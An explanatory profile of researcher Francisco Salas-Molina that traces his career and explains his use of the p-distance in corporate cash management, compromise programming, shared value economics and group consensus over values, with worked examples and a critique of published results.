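# Francisco Salas-Molina: from corporate cash management to the aggregation of human values

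## His career and the distance measure his work relies on

Francisco Salas-Molina is a researcher at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), on its campus in Alcoy, in the Spanish province of Alicante. He trained as an engineer and works on decisions in which several goals conflict, a field called multicriteria decision-making. Most of his papers deal with one practical case, the cash management problem, in which a firm decides each day how much money to keep in its bank accounts and how much to invest for the short term. A firm gives up interest if it holds a lot of cash and risks an overdraft if it holds very little, so usually no choice is best for every goal.

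He has also worked with researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish National Research Council (IIIA-CSIC), near Barcelona, on how to compute one collective judgement for people who disagree, including about moral values. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) is one article from this work, and he is the last of its eight authors. It is part of research on human-centred AI.

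Managing a company's cash and aggregating people's values can be approached in the same way. A cash manager who weighs cost against risk can describe a perfect outcome, accept that no available option reaches it, and look for the option that comes closest. A committee whose members want different things can do the same. Which option is closest depends on how the individual shortfalls are combined, and Salas-Molina repeatedly uses one family of formulas to combine them, the Minkowski distance, or p-distance.

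### From a spinning company to two universities

He holds two engineering degrees from the UPV, a technical one in industrial electronics and another in industrial organization, and a master's in business creation from the Universitat de València. His publisher's biography, Parolas Languages' *Francisco Salas Molina*, lists these degrees without dates. Its earliest date is 2008, when he won the Ruralcaja foundation's first prize for the best business article in a competition organised by the Fundesem business school in Alicante.

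By May 2016, Salas-Molina was doing research from inside a company, Hilaturas Ferre, S.A. (roughly "Ferre Spinning Mills"), in the small town of Banyeres de Mariola. *Empowering cash managers to achieve cost savings by improving predictive accuracy* (Salas-Molina, Martin and colleagues, 2016) lists the company as his affiliation and gives a company e-mail address for him. It doesn't give his job title, so it is unclear whether he ran the firm's treasury or did something else there. The paper compares ways of forecasting a firm's daily cash flow, using 2,717 working days of net cash flow from one Spanish textile company and 1,218 from another. It doesn't name either company, so it is also unclear whether one of them was his employer.

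His doctorate overlapped with his job at Hilaturas Ferre. He signed the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Data-driven decision-making and its application to the corporate cash management problem* (Salas Molina, 2017), in Banyeres de Mariola in September 2017 and thanked his friends and co-workers at the company, so he was presumably still there. The university's repository, RiuNet, dates the thesis 24 January 2018 on its page *Salas Molina, Francisco*, which is why both years appear in references to it. The thesis has three parts. One covers forecasting cash flows from data, another covers choosing cash policies by risk as well as cost, and the last covers managing several bank accounts at once and includes a Python software library. In 2019 the thesis won the award for the best doctoral thesis in multicriteria decision-making from the multicriteria group of the Spanish Society of Statistics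 and Operations Research.

His affiliation after that is harder to trace, partly because two universities have similar names. The Universitat de València is the city's general university, while the UPV is its technical university and has a branch in Alcoy. *A stochastic goal programming model to derive stable cash management policies*, written with Rodriguez-Aguilar and Pla-Santamaria and published in a February 2020 journal issue, gives his affiliation as the Universitat de València. The publisher's biography also lists him there, as a professor in the business management department of the faculty of economics. The biography is undated but mentions the 2019 prize, so it dates from 2019 or later.

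His address then changes to Alcoy in *A multidimensional review of the cash management problem* (Salas-Molina, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Guillen, 2023), a preprint dated 3 March 2023. He also gives an Alcoy address in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2024) and in the article with Lera-Leri. His entry in EconPapers, an index of economics papers, lists his workplace as the UPV's department of economics and social sciences (*Details about Francisco Salas-Molina*, last updated on 9 January 2024).

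He likely worked first at Hilaturas Ferre, then at the Universitat de València, then at the UPV in Alcoy, which would make the publisher's biography out of date in listing the Valencia post as current. The years are much less certain than the order. He seems to have moved to the Universitat de València between September 2017 and the start of 2020, and to Alcoy between then and March 2023. RiuNet does not narrow this down. It lists the Alcoy department on papers he published in 2019 and 2020, and even on his thesis, so it probably assigns the department by author and not by the post he held at the time. He may also have worked at both universities for a while.

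There is no sign of a later move. In Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues (2025), *An Empirical Evaluation of Distance Metrics in Hierarchical Risk Parity Methods*, published online on 14 February 2025, he shares an affiliation with David Pla-Santamaria, whose affiliation on the 2020 paper was in Alcoy. The summer newsletter of the Spanish multicriteria group, GEDM (2026), lists two more papers he co-wrote in 2026, one on the quality of innovation indicators and the other on measuring the circular economy. His chapter in *Decisión multicriterio* (2026), a collection edited by Mármol Conde, Bilbao Terol and Jiménez Martín, is about bringing economic, social and environmental factors into business decisions. He also writes popular mathematics books, on subjects including the Fibonacci sequence, the Nash equilibrium, Alan Turing and Maryam Mirzakhani.

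### The people he works with

In his thesis acknowledgements, Salas-Molina describes his three supervisors as the scientist, the entrepreneur and the professor. The scientist is Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar of IIIA-CSIC. The entrepreneur is Francisco J. Martin of BigML, a machine-learning company in Corvallis, Oregon. The professor is Pablo Díaz García of the UPV, apparently from its department of textile and paper engineering, since RiuNet lists that department on the works Salas-Molina wrote with him but not on those Salas-Molina wrote alone.

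The tie to an AI institute therefore goes back to the doctorate. It began with using machine learning to predict cash flows, and the work on values came later. Filippo Bistaffa, also of IIIA-CSIC, first appears as a co-author in 2020, on a working paper about the economics of shared value listed in RePEc's *Francisco Salas-Molina*. The three men then wrote the consensus paper, whose journal version dates from 2023. The value-systems article of 2024 added co-authors from Delft University of Technology and the Universitat de Barcelona, with Roger Lera-Leri of IIIA-CSIC as first author.

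Pla-Santamaria is Salas-Molina's regular co-author on finance. RePEc's index, which is incomplete, lists 19 journal articles by Salas-Molina between 2017 and 2023. Pla-Santamaria co-wrote 12 of them and Rodríguez-Aguilar 11. Rodríguez-Aguilar co-wrote both the first work on cash-flow forecasting and the papers on consensus and values.

### How the p-distance works

Suppose that three people answer a question with a number, and that their answers are 0, 1 and 10. Somebody has to report a single answer, c, on behalf of all three. Each person then has a gap between their own answer and c, which the later papers call a residual. The p-distance raises every gap to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root of the sum:

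distance = ( |c − 0|^p + |c − 1|^p + |c − 10|^p )^(1/p)

The consensus is the value of c that makes this distance as small as possible. It does not mean that anybody agrees with it.

The root returns the total to the original units and does not affect the choice of c. The exponent p determines how much more large gaps count than small ones. With p = 1, the formula adds the gaps, so a gap of 9 counts nine times as much as a gap of 1. With p = 2 it counts 81 times as much, and with p = 3 it counts 729 times as much. As p grows, the largest gap increasingly dominates the total, and at p = infinity the distance equals the largest gap.

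When p = 1, the best single answer is the median, c = 1, which gives a total gap of 1 + 0 + 9 = 10. Moving c up by a tenth shrinks the third person's gap by a tenth but widens each of the other two by a tenth, so the total grows. Moving c down also raises the total, because it brings the answer closer to the first person but further from the other two.

With p = 2 the best answer is the mean, 11/3 or about 3.67, where the gaps below (3.67 and 2.67) add up to the gap above (6.33). With p = infinity only the largest gap matters, so the best answer is 5, halfway between the extremes.

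| p | Closest single answer | The three gaps | Total gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (median) | 1, 0, 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 3.67 (mean) | 3.67, 2.67, 6.33 | 12.67 | 6.33 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 4.42, 3.42, 5.58 | 13.42 | 5.58 |
| infinity | 5 (midpoint of the extremes) | 5, 4, 5 | 14 | 5 |

From the top row to the bottom one, the largest gap falls from 9 to 5 while the total rises from 10 to 14. In this example, each point taken off the largest gap adds exactly one point to the total, because raising the answer by one point between 1 and 5 moves it one point closer to the third person and one point further from each of the other two. Most of the movement happens at low values of p. The answer has risen by 3.42 of its eventual 4 points at p = 3, and it stands at 4.97 at p = 10.

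Arithmetic cannot determine whether taking four points off the worst gap is worth adding four points to the total. The consensus papers treat the choice of p as an ethical one, with p = 1 as the utilitarian end and p = infinity as the egalitarian end.

The choice of p also determines whose answers affect the consensus. If the third person had said 100 instead of 10, the median would have stayed at 1, but the mean would have risen to 33.67 and the midpoint to 50. A high p therefore protects people whose views are far from everyone else's, but it equally protects people who exaggerate. With the original answers, the middle person has the most influence at p = 1, where their answer is the consensus, and none at p = infinity, where any answer from 0 to 10 would have left the consensus at 5. At p = 1, an even number of people can also produce ties. If only the first and third people had voted,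 every number from 0 to 10 would have given the same total distance of 10.

The gaps in the formula can also belong to goals instead of people. Compromise programming uses one gap for each goal and picks the feasible option closest to an ideal point, where every goal has its best value. For a cash policy, one gap might be how much more it costs than the cheapest policy, and another how much riskier it is than the safest, once the two are on a common scale. The lower p is, the more a policy's low cost can make up for its high risk.

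The example of the three answers has the same form. The answers can be treated as the coordinates of one point, (0, 1, 10), which is ideal in the sense that everybody gets their own answer. A single shared answer is a point of the form (c, c, c), and all such points lie on a diagonal line that does not pass through the ideal point. Computing the consensus means finding the point on the line nearest to the ideal point. The finance problem involves the same search, but the feasible options are cash policies instead of points on a diagonal.

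Salas-Molina measured distances of this general kind before he wrote about groups of people. His thesis has one chapter on distance indexes for finding robust cash policies and another on compromise programming. *On the use of multiple criteria distance indexes* (Salas-Molina, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Pla-Santamaria, 2019) covers the same topic as the first of these chapters. He gave Hilaturas Ferre as his affiliation on that paper, though it appeared in a printed issue only after he had finished his doctorate.

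Salas-Molina later applied the p-distance to subjects that have little to do with cash. Two 2023 papers in the RiuNet list use it explicitly. In one, he and three co-authors studied how to choose among options when nothing is known about the probabilities of future events, and showed that several existing decision rules are special cases of a single ranking method based on the p-distance. The other ranks fuzzy numbers, which represent imprecise quantities, and applies the ranking to credit applicants. The same list includes a 2022 conference paper about teaching operations management in business schools, where mathematics that challenges the engineers is too hard for the lawyers. He and his colleagues proposed that teachers choose their methods by distance to an ideal point.

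## Managing company cash by cost and risk

A firm's bank balance changes every day as customers pay and bills fall due. In his thesis, Salas Molina compares the account to a water tank whose level has to stay between two marks. The firm loses interest on idle cash, which is called the holding cost, and pays charges on any overdraft. It also pays for each transfer between the account and its investments, so correcting the balance every evening would be wasteful.

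### The Miller-Orr model

In 1952 the economist William Baumol treated cash as a kind of inventory and assumed that a firm knows its payments in advance. In 1966 Merton Miller and Daniel Orr assumed the opposite, that cash flows are completely random. In their model the balance rises or falls by a fixed amount with equal probability, like a series of coin tosses. The firm sets a lower limit l, an upper limit h and a return level z between them, and does nothing while the balance stays inside the limits. When the balance reaches h, the firm invests enough to bring it down to z, and when it reaches l, the firm sells investments to bring it up to z.

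Limits that are far apart require few transfers but leave a lot of cash idle. Given a lower limit, the cheapest settings are:

z = l + (3γσ² / 4v)^(1/3)

h = 3z − 2l

Here γ is the cost of one transfer, v is the return lost per day on each euro held, and σ² is the variance of the daily net cash flow. Suppose the lower limit is zero, a transfer costs €50, the lost return is 0.05% a day and the standard deviation of the daily net cash flow is €10,000. The return level is then about €19,600 and the upper limit about €58,700. The return level is a third of the way up rather than halfway because every euro in the account costs the company some return. The cube root makes the settings fairly insensitive to bank fees, since z doubles only when a transfer costs eight times as much.

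The formula has no term for overdraft charges, so the manager has to choose the lower limit by judgement. Salas-Molina also examined 58,005 daily observations from 54 small and medium-sized Spanish companies and found that the usual assumptions about cash flows, such as a normal distribution and no correlation between days, were unlikely to hold. If cash flows have patterns, a firm may be able to save money by forecasting them.

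### How much better forecasts saved

Salas-Molina and colleagues tested this by comparing four methods in their forecasting study on two textile companies, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2017. Autoregression predicts a cash flow from earlier ones. Linear regression used the day of the month and the day of the week. Random forests average the predictions of many decision trees. Radial basis functions predict from a day's similarity to typical past cases.

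They scored each method by dividing its squared error by the squared error of always predicting the average. A ratio of 0 means a perfect forecast, and a ratio of 1 means the method did no better than predicting the average. The scores below are means over forecasts from 1 to 100 days ahead. The savings are for the best method at each firm.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error ratio, autoregression | 1.00 | 1.00 |
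| Error ratio, linear regression | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Error ratio, radial basis functions | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Error ratio, random forest | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Cost saving, low-risk policy | 64% | 51% |
| Cost saving, medium-risk policy | 72% | 52% |
| Cost saving, high-risk policy | 54% | 44% |

At the first firm, most of the improvement came from using dates as inputs. Ordinary linear regression with these inputs did almost as well as the random forest.

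To measure savings, the researchers ran the same cash policy twice, once with the best forecast and once with the average as the forecast, and compared the daily costs. The policy used upper and lower limits, as Miller and Orr's does. In the low-risk version, only 5% of the firm's cash flows were large enough to take the balance from the lower limit to below zero, compared with 10% in the medium-risk version and 15% in the high-risk version. The main scenario had transfer fees of €1 to €5, a holding cost of 10% to 20% a year and an overdraft charge of 30%.

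Better forecasts saved money at both firms, but the savings were not proportional to the gains in accuracy. The first firm's best forecast reduced squared error by 32% and costs by 54% to 72%. The second firm's best forecast reduced squared error by only 7% but still cut costs by about half. These are only two firms, but the reduction in error seems a poor guide to how much another firm would save.

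Nearly all of the savings seem to have come from avoided overdrafts. The first firm's savings averaged 182, 1,398 and 2,034 a day at the three risk levels, presumably in euros. Salas-Molina and colleagues then replaced the 30% overdraft charge with charges of 10%, 20% and 40%, which average 23.3%, or 22% less. The savings at both firms fell by 22% or 23% at every risk level. A firm that already keeps enough cash to rule out overdrafts would probably save much less. The savings were also sensitive to unexpected cash flows. When the researchers replaced 5% of the first firm's cash flows with random values, its low-risk saving dropped from 64% to 8%.

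They also proposed a way to estimate the value of a better forecast before paying for one. They added random noise to the real cash flows to create artificial forecasts of varying accuracy, then calculated the savings from each. Under the high-risk policy, savings rose almost in a straight line as the forecast error fell. Under the low-risk policy, savings levelled off, and the first firm's random forest had already reached that plateau, so further work on its forecasts would have saved nothing.

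### Risk as a second goal

The forecasting study treated risk as a setting and measured success by cost alone. In *A multi-objective approach to the cash management problem* (2016), Salas-Molina, Pla Santamaría and Rodriguez Aguilar made reducing risk a separate goal, measuring risk by the standard deviation of the daily cost. Two policies might both cost €20 a day on average, one with a standard deviation of €2 and the other with €10. A manager who looks only at average cost has no reason to prefer the first, although its costs are much easier to plan for.

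The thesis chapter based on that paper applies the idea to 1,000 daily cash flows from a Spanish industrial company. Salas Molina tried 57,400 combinations of lower limit, return level and upper limit, and calculated the average cost and the risk of each. He then discarded every policy that another policy matched or beat on both goals. The policies left over form the efficient frontier. These are five of them, from the scenario with medium bank charges:

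| Policy | Average daily cost | Standard deviation of daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | €358 | €528 |
| 9 | €363 | €451 |
| 10 | €366 | €423 |
| 16 | €374 | €362 |
| 18 | €381 | €358 |

Each policy in the table is safer than the one above it and costs more. Policy 18 costs €23 a day more than policy 7 and has a standard deviation €170 lower. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the manager minds an unpredictable cost, so it can't be determined from the data. The frontier does show where extra safety costs little. Moving from policy 10 to policy 16 lowers the standard deviation by €61 for €8 a day, while moving from 16 to 18 lowers it by only €4 for another €7 a day.

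### Choosing by compromise programming

Compromise programming turns the manager's preferences into a choice in four steps:

1. Put the goals on a common scale. The cost index is (cost − lowest cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost), using the lowest and highest costs on the frontier. The risk index has the same form. Both run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).
2. Fix the ideal point. Here it is (0, 0), the lowest cost together with the lowest risk, which no available policy achieves.
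3. Choose a weight for each goal. A cautious manager might give risk twice the weight of cost.
4. Calculate each policy's weighted p-distance from the ideal point and pick the policy with the smallest.

Policies 9 and 10 show how the choice of p can matter. With equal weights, their distances are:

| | Cost index | Risk index | Distance at p = 1 | Distance at p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 9 | 0.276 | 0.262 | 0.537 | 0.276 |
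| Policy 10 | 0.323 | 0.212 | 0.535 | 0.323 |

(The first distance for policy 9 comes from unrounded indexes.) At p = 1 the two indexes are added together. Policy 10 is 0.047 worse than policy 9 on cost but 0.050 better on risk, so it is slightly better overall. At p = infinity only the worse index counts. For both policies that is the cost index, which is lower for policy 9, so policy 9 is better. It is already better at p = 2. Changing the weights can move the choice much further than changing p does here. If risk counts twice as much as cost, policy 16 is the best at p = 1.

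The first step also affects the result, before the manager has expressed any preference. On this frontier the cost index spans a little over €60 and the risk index about €570. Equal weights therefore treat €1 of average cost as equivalent to about €9 of standard deviation, and this exchange rate depends on the most extreme policies on the frontier. If the range of risk had been 10% wider, policy 9 would have beaten policy 10 at p = 1 as well.

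Salas Molina compared policy 10 with simpler rules using a combined score for cost and risk. Lower scores are better, and making no transfers scores 100. Policy 10 scored 22. Miller and Orr's formula scored 359 with a lower limit of zero and 85 with a lower limit of two standard deviations of the daily cash flow. The result for a zero limit is unsurprising because the formula ignores overdraft charges, which were 20% in this scenario. The comparison probably overstates policy 10's advantage, because he seems to have scored it on the same cash flows he used to find it. In the next chapter of the thesis, he addresses this by testing policies on data held back from the search.

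In a 2019 paper listed by RiuNet, he compared eight measures of risk and found that those based on deviations in cost captured risk better than those based on deviations from a target balance. In a 2018 paper in the same list, he and his coauthors Rodríguez-Aguilar and Díaz García compared cash models by cost and risk under different operating conditions.

### Several accounts and later finance work

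Most firms have more than one bank account, and limits on a single balance don't determine which account to draw on. The thesis therefore drops the limits and calculates the transfers directly by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution when costs and constraints are linear. PyCaMa, the Python library that came out of the thesis, does this for one or several accounts and can include both cost and risk in the calculation.

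He still used limits in *Fitting random cash management models to data* (Salas-Molina, 2019), which uses a related optimisation method to fit a model with limits directly to a firm's past cash flows, without first fitting a forecasting model. The paper can look newer than it is because he posted a preprint in January 2024. A 2023 review of the cash management problem by Salas-Molina and colleagues and a 2026 paper on choosing investments are better evidence that the finance work continued.

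Other researchers have used Salas-Molina's work on managing cash across several accounts. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions in which forecasts improve during the day while some transfer routes close. The team, from the payments company Ant International and two Chinese universities, built artificial networks of five and ten accounts, drawing on multi-account models that included one Salas-Molina and three co-authors published in 2021. They were mainly interested in reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and error. On both networks, however, a conventional optimisation program that planned ahead from forecasts outperformed every learned policy on average. With five accounts, it scored −330, against −434 for the best learned policy (higher is better).

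Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a real system with 27 accounts and hourly decisions. On historical data from 94 business days, it raised estimated daily net income by 8.25% on average. They cite Salas-Molina's model for the artificial networks, so this result is little evidence of how well his own methods would work in practice.

### Choices without probabilities

The cash models estimate risk from past data. Sometimes a manager can list the possible scenarios but has no idea how likely each one is, a situation called strict uncertainty. Several classical rules apply. Laplace's rule picks the option with the highest total payoff across all scenarios, and Wald's picks the one with the best worst case. Savage's rule minimises the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best payoff available in a scenario. Hurwicz's rule mixes the best and worst cases.

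In *New decision rules under strict uncertainty and a general distance-based approach*, Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues (2023) expressed these rules in terms of the p-distance. Three of them are easy to check by hand. Savage's and Laplace's rules both use the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff in each scenario. Savage's rule sets p = infinity and picks the option whose largest gap, its maximum regret, is smallest. Laplace's rule sets p = 1 and picks the option with the smallest total gap, which is also the one with the highest total payoff. Wald's rule also sets p = infinity, but it measures every gap from one high payoff common to all the scenarios, so an option's largest gap is always in its worst case.

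In *Strict Uncertainty Analysis with Fuzzy Payoffs and its Application to Portfolio Selection*, Salas-Molina, Dutta and Martínez (2026) extended the classical rules to imprecise payoffs. An investor can enter the lowest, most likely and highest values for each scenario instead of a single number.

### From one manager's goals to several parties

In all of this work, one decision-maker weighs several goals or scenarios. *Shared value economics* (Salas-Molina, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Bistaffa, 2020) applied compromise programming to goals that belong to different parties. "Shared value" is Michael Porter and Mark Kramer's term for company policies that make a firm more competitive and also improve economic and social conditions in the communities where it operates. It does not mean moral values. Critics have called the concept vague and unoriginal, and have said it ignores tensions between social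 and economic goals.

The 2020 paper tries to define the concept precisely with three axioms. The first, coalition formation, requires at least two parties to cooperate. The second, sustainability, requires the coalition's value to depend on at least one economic goal and one social or environmental goal. The third, consistency, requires conclusions to follow logically and be empirically testable. A lone investor who chooses ethical shares fails the first axiom, while a fund that asks its investors about their financial and social preferences can satisfy all three.

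In the cash models, the weights express one manager's preferences, whereas here Salas-Molina and colleagues use them to represent each party's bargaining power. A large weight on an employer's goal means that the employer is strong, but it doesn't imply that its goal should count for more. They describe an exponent of p = 1 as giving the maximum total achievement and p = infinity as giving the maximum balance between the parties.

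The example is an invented law firm that pays women less than men. The employees want equal pay, and the firm wants profit. The equality index is women's pay as a share of men's, and the profit index runs from 0 at equal pay to 1 when women earn nothing. At first, the frontier is profit = 1 − equality, so any gain in equality lowers profit by the same amount. A further assumption is that fairer pay leads women to attend training that makes them more productive, which changes the frontier to profit = 1 − equality².

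With equal bargaining power, the highest total on the new frontier is 1.25, with equality at 0.5 and profit at 0.75. At the most balanced point, both are about 0.62 and the total is 1.24. Choosing balance therefore raises women's pay from 50% to about 62% of men's and reduces total achievement only slightly.

Even so, the balanced solution leaves women with lower pay than men, which Salas-Molina and colleagues call the "paradox of equality". If the employees have four times the firm's bargaining power, it raises women's pay to only 83% of men's. But the paradox depends on p. With the same weights, p = 1 gives fully equal pay, because every step towards equality gains more than it loses.

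The framework rests on what the paper calls its main assumption, that shared value can be measured. The authors measure it by the growth in the area under the frontier. In the law firm the area grows from 1/2 to 2/3, so the training creates 1/6 of a unit of shared value. That figure depends on a productivity effect the authors made up. They report no data from a real firm, although their own third axiom requires empirical testing.

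The choice of scale is a more basic problem. The equality index starts at women earning nothing, which is hardly realistic for a law firm. If the index started at a realistic minimum of, say, 70% of men's pay, the balanced point on the original frontier would move from 50% to 85%, even though no one's preferences or power had changed. The parties would have to agree on the best and worst outcomes before they could measure shared value, and the paper doesn't explain how they could do so.

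## Computing a group consensus under several ethical principles

Each party in the law firm example has its own goal, whereas members of a committee or citizens' panel usually judge the same options and disagree about them. In 2023 Salas-Molina and colleagues published a method for combining such judgements into a single set for the whole group.

They built on work by Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero, who had used the p-distance to compute a consensus since 1999. In *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (2011), González-Pachón and Romero described a conflict between the majority principle and respect for minority groups. In *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (2016), they argued that three well-known principles are special cases of minimising a p-distance. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian principle corresponds to p = 1, and John Rawls's egalitarian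 principle to p = infinity. Karl Marx's principle requires everyone's gap from the consensus to be equal, which is usually impossible, so González-Pachón and Romero approximated it.

Their technique, goal programming, replaces each absolute gap with two variables, one for answers above the consensus and one for answers below it. This keeps the problem linear at p = 1 and p = infinity. Any other p raises the gaps to a power, which made the calculation too demanding, so they could compute the consensus only at those two ends of the range.

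Salas-Molina and colleagues illustrate the utilitarian and Rawlsian ends with a city that can build either a car park or a bike lane. They treat the car park as the utilitarian choice because most residents drive, and the bike lane as the Rawlsian choice because cyclists are the worst-off group. But a utilitarian maximizes total welfare, which depends on how much each person gains as well as how many people gain. If 80 drivers would each gain one unit of welfare from the car park and 20 cyclists would each gain five from the bike lane, the car park would produce 80 units and the bike lane 100.

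### From judgements to a distance

Each person fills in a square table that compares every option with every other. An entry of 3 might mean that clean water is three times as important as quiet, in which case the mirrored entry, quiet against water, is 1/3. The tables take a lot of work to fill in, since five options need 25 entries where a ranking needs five, but unlike a ranking, they record how strongly someone prefers one option to another.

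The consensus is another table of the same size. Its distance from the individual tables is:

distance = ( sum of (wᵢ × |Rᵢⱼₖ − Sⱼₖ|)^p )^(1/p)

Rᵢⱼₖ is person i's comparison of option j with option k, Sⱼₖ is the group's, and wᵢ is person i's weight. The sum runs over all people and all pairs of different options. When p is finite and the only restriction is a range of allowed values, each Sⱼₖ can be computed separately. With equal weights, Sⱼₖ is then the median of people's answers at p = 1 and the mean at p = 2.

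The formula also raises the weights to the power p, so a weight can't represent the size of a group at every p. If one person has a weight of 2 and another a weight of 1, their weights become 4 and 1 at p = 2, and the consensus lies four-fifths of the way towards the first person's view. If two people with a weight of 1 each held that view instead, the consensus would lie only two-thirds of the way towards it.

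### Why any value of p can be solved

The main technical step in the 2023 paper is to rewrite the problem in a form that mathematicians already know how to solve. Salas-Molina and colleagues put all the individual answers in one long column of numbers, b, and the unknown consensus in a shorter column, x. With seven people and five options, b has 175 entries and x has 25. The matrix A makes seven copies of x, one to compare with each person's answers. (If the weights differ, A multiplies each copy by that person's weight, and b contains weighted answers.) The list of all the gaps is then Ax − b, and the problem becomes:

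minimise ‖Ax − b‖ₚ

The double bars stand for the p-norm, which combines the gaps in the same way as the p-distance. This is a norm approximation problem, also called ℓp-regression.

Norms are convex, which means that the norm halfway between two candidate solutions is never higher than the average of its values at the two. If any restrictions on the consensus are also convex, a search that keeps lowering the norm can't get stuck at a minimum that is only local. This holds for every p from 1 to infinity, so standard commercial solvers can compute the consensus.

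Convexity guarantees that a solver can find the smallest distance. Only one solution attains it when p is strictly between 1 and infinity, but many can when p is 1 or infinity.

Keeping the problem convex also limits what the method can require of the consensus. Suppose two people compare the importance of water to that of quiet, and one answers 9 and the other 1. At p = 2 the group's entry is the average, 5. The answers for quiet compared to water are 1/9 and 1, which average about 0.56. In the consensus, water would then be five times as important as quiet, but quiet would be more than half as important as water. Requiring mirrored entries to multiply to 1 would prevent this, but it would make the set of allowed solutions non-convex. In the paper, individuals' answers follow this rule, but the only stated restriction on a consensus of this kind is that its entries stay within a range.

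### Combining several principles

Some members of a group may favour p = 1 and others p = infinity. Salas-Molina and colleagues allow for this by minimising a weighted sum of distances, one for each principle. The weight on a principle might reflect how many people support it. This sum is still convex, so the same solvers work.

However, the distances have very different scales. In the paper's test, the smallest possible distance is 184.17 at p = 1, where it adds up many gaps, and 4 at p = infinity, where it is a single gap. When the researchers gave the two principles equal weight, the consensus was the same as the one for p = 1 alone.

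This is because, with seven equally weighted people, moving an entry away from the median lengthens at least four gaps and shortens at most three. Reducing the largest gap by one point therefore adds at least one point to the total, so the sum of the two distances can't fall.

Their solution is to divide each distance by the smallest value it can reach on its own. A solver first computes the best result for each principle separately, then minimises:

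(total gap / 184.17) + (largest gap / 4)

Reducing the largest gap by one point now counts as much as reducing the total gap by about 46 points. In effect, a 1% rise in the total above its minimum counts the same as a 1% rise in the largest gap above its minimum. This convention is reasonable, but it is still a choice about how to trade one measure against the other, as it was when Salas-Molina put cost and risk on a common scale. The published formula also weights all principles equally, so a group that wanted to give one more weight would have to multiply its term by an extra factor.

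To check that the terms are balanced, the researchers calculate their variance. Reweighting reduces the variance for p = 1 and p = infinity from 7,936 to zero, to two decimal places. Most of this reduction comes from the division itself, which brings both terms close to 1. On the new scale, even the plain p = 1 consensus would have a variance of only about 0.06, so the residuals are better evidence that reweighting changes the result.

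### The Lycksele test

The test uses data that González-Pachón and Romero had also used, from a forest-planning project in Lycksele, Sweden. Seven people who use the forest for leisure compared the importance of five criteria. The table shows the residuals, or gaps from the consensus.

| Principles | Mean residual | Largest residual | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1.05 | 6.00 | 2.47 |
| p = 2 | 1.20 | 4.57 | 1.45 |
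| p = infinity | 3.03 | 4.00 | 1.75 |
| 1 and infinity, not reweighted | 1.05 | 6.00 | 2.47 |
| 1 and 2, reweighted | 1.10 | 5.78 | 1.88 |
| 1 and infinity, reweighted | 1.13 | 4.00 | 1.92 |
| 2 and infinity, reweighted | 1.21 | 4.00 | 1.45 |
| 1, 2 and infinity, reweighted | 1.15 | 4.00 | 1.70 |

Reweighting matters when p = 1 is included. The reweighted combination of p = 1 and p = infinity cuts the largest residual from 6 to 4 and raises the mean by only about 7%. For p = 2 and p = infinity, reweighting does not change the results.

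The row for p = infinity is misleading because it makes egalitarianism look worse for the average person than it has to be. The reported solution has a mean residual of 3.03, almost three times that of p = 1. Three of the mixes have the same largest residual, 4, but means between 1.13 and 1.21. They satisfy the p = infinity rule equally well, so the rule has more than one best solution.

This happens because the most disputed comparison determines how small the largest gap can be. If the two most distant answers to one comparison are 1 and 9, the largest gap between the consensus and any answer is at least 4. On every other comparison, any value that keeps all the gaps at 4 or less is equally good. If seven people all answered 3 to one of those comparisons, a consensus of 6 would still be optimal.

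Something like this seems to have happened in Lycksele. The reported means fit an average over all 175 entries, including the 35 that compare a criterion with itself. Everyone agrees on those 35, so their gaps should be zero. If they were zero, a mean of 3.03 would require a variance of at least 2.3, but the reported variance is 1.75. The solver probably returned a consensus that differed from everyone even on those entries.

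The figure of 3.03 is therefore a poor measure of how much is lost by adopting the egalitarian principle, because it depends on which of many equally good solutions the solver happened to return. A tie-breaking rule would fix this, for example by choosing, among the solutions that minimize the largest gap, the one with the smallest total gap. Combining p = 1 and p = infinity does roughly that here.

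The problem also weakens the paper's conclusion that values of p from 3 upwards are not significantly different from p = infinity, because that comparison depends partly on an arbitrary solution.

### Whether distance measures welfare

The formula measures how far a collective judgement is from each person's own, whereas Bentham and Rawls were concerned with how well people's lives go. Salas-Molina and colleagues describe the distance as a proxy for an ethical principle and call its negative a utility. They also call p = 1 the principle of "maximum freedom", although Bentham's principle is usually understood as maximising happiness.

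Closeness is sometimes a plausible proxy for how well the consensus suits someone, for example if the recreationists' answers reflect what they enjoy in the forest. But two people can be equally far from the consensus and have very different stakes. One might live next to the forest and have nowhere else to walk, while the other visits once a year. Someone might also rank nature conservation highly for the sake of future generations and lose nothing personally if the group ranks it lower.

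Economists who use the two principles usually assume more. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), the economist John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism requires utilities that have meaningful sizes and can be compared between people. Rawls's rule requires only that people can be ranked by who is better or worse off. A gap of 2 on a questionnaire doesn't establish either kind of comparison.

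*Optimal Voting* (2026) also uses a family of formulas with one parameter, running from utilitarian to Rawlsian, but applies it directly to the voters' utilities. That is closer to what the philosophers meant, though it requires knowing the utilities, which a survey of judgements doesn't measure. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) still use distance, but make the assumption explicit by defining a person's utility as closeness to that person's own judgement. This utility falls faster with distance on matters the person cares about more.

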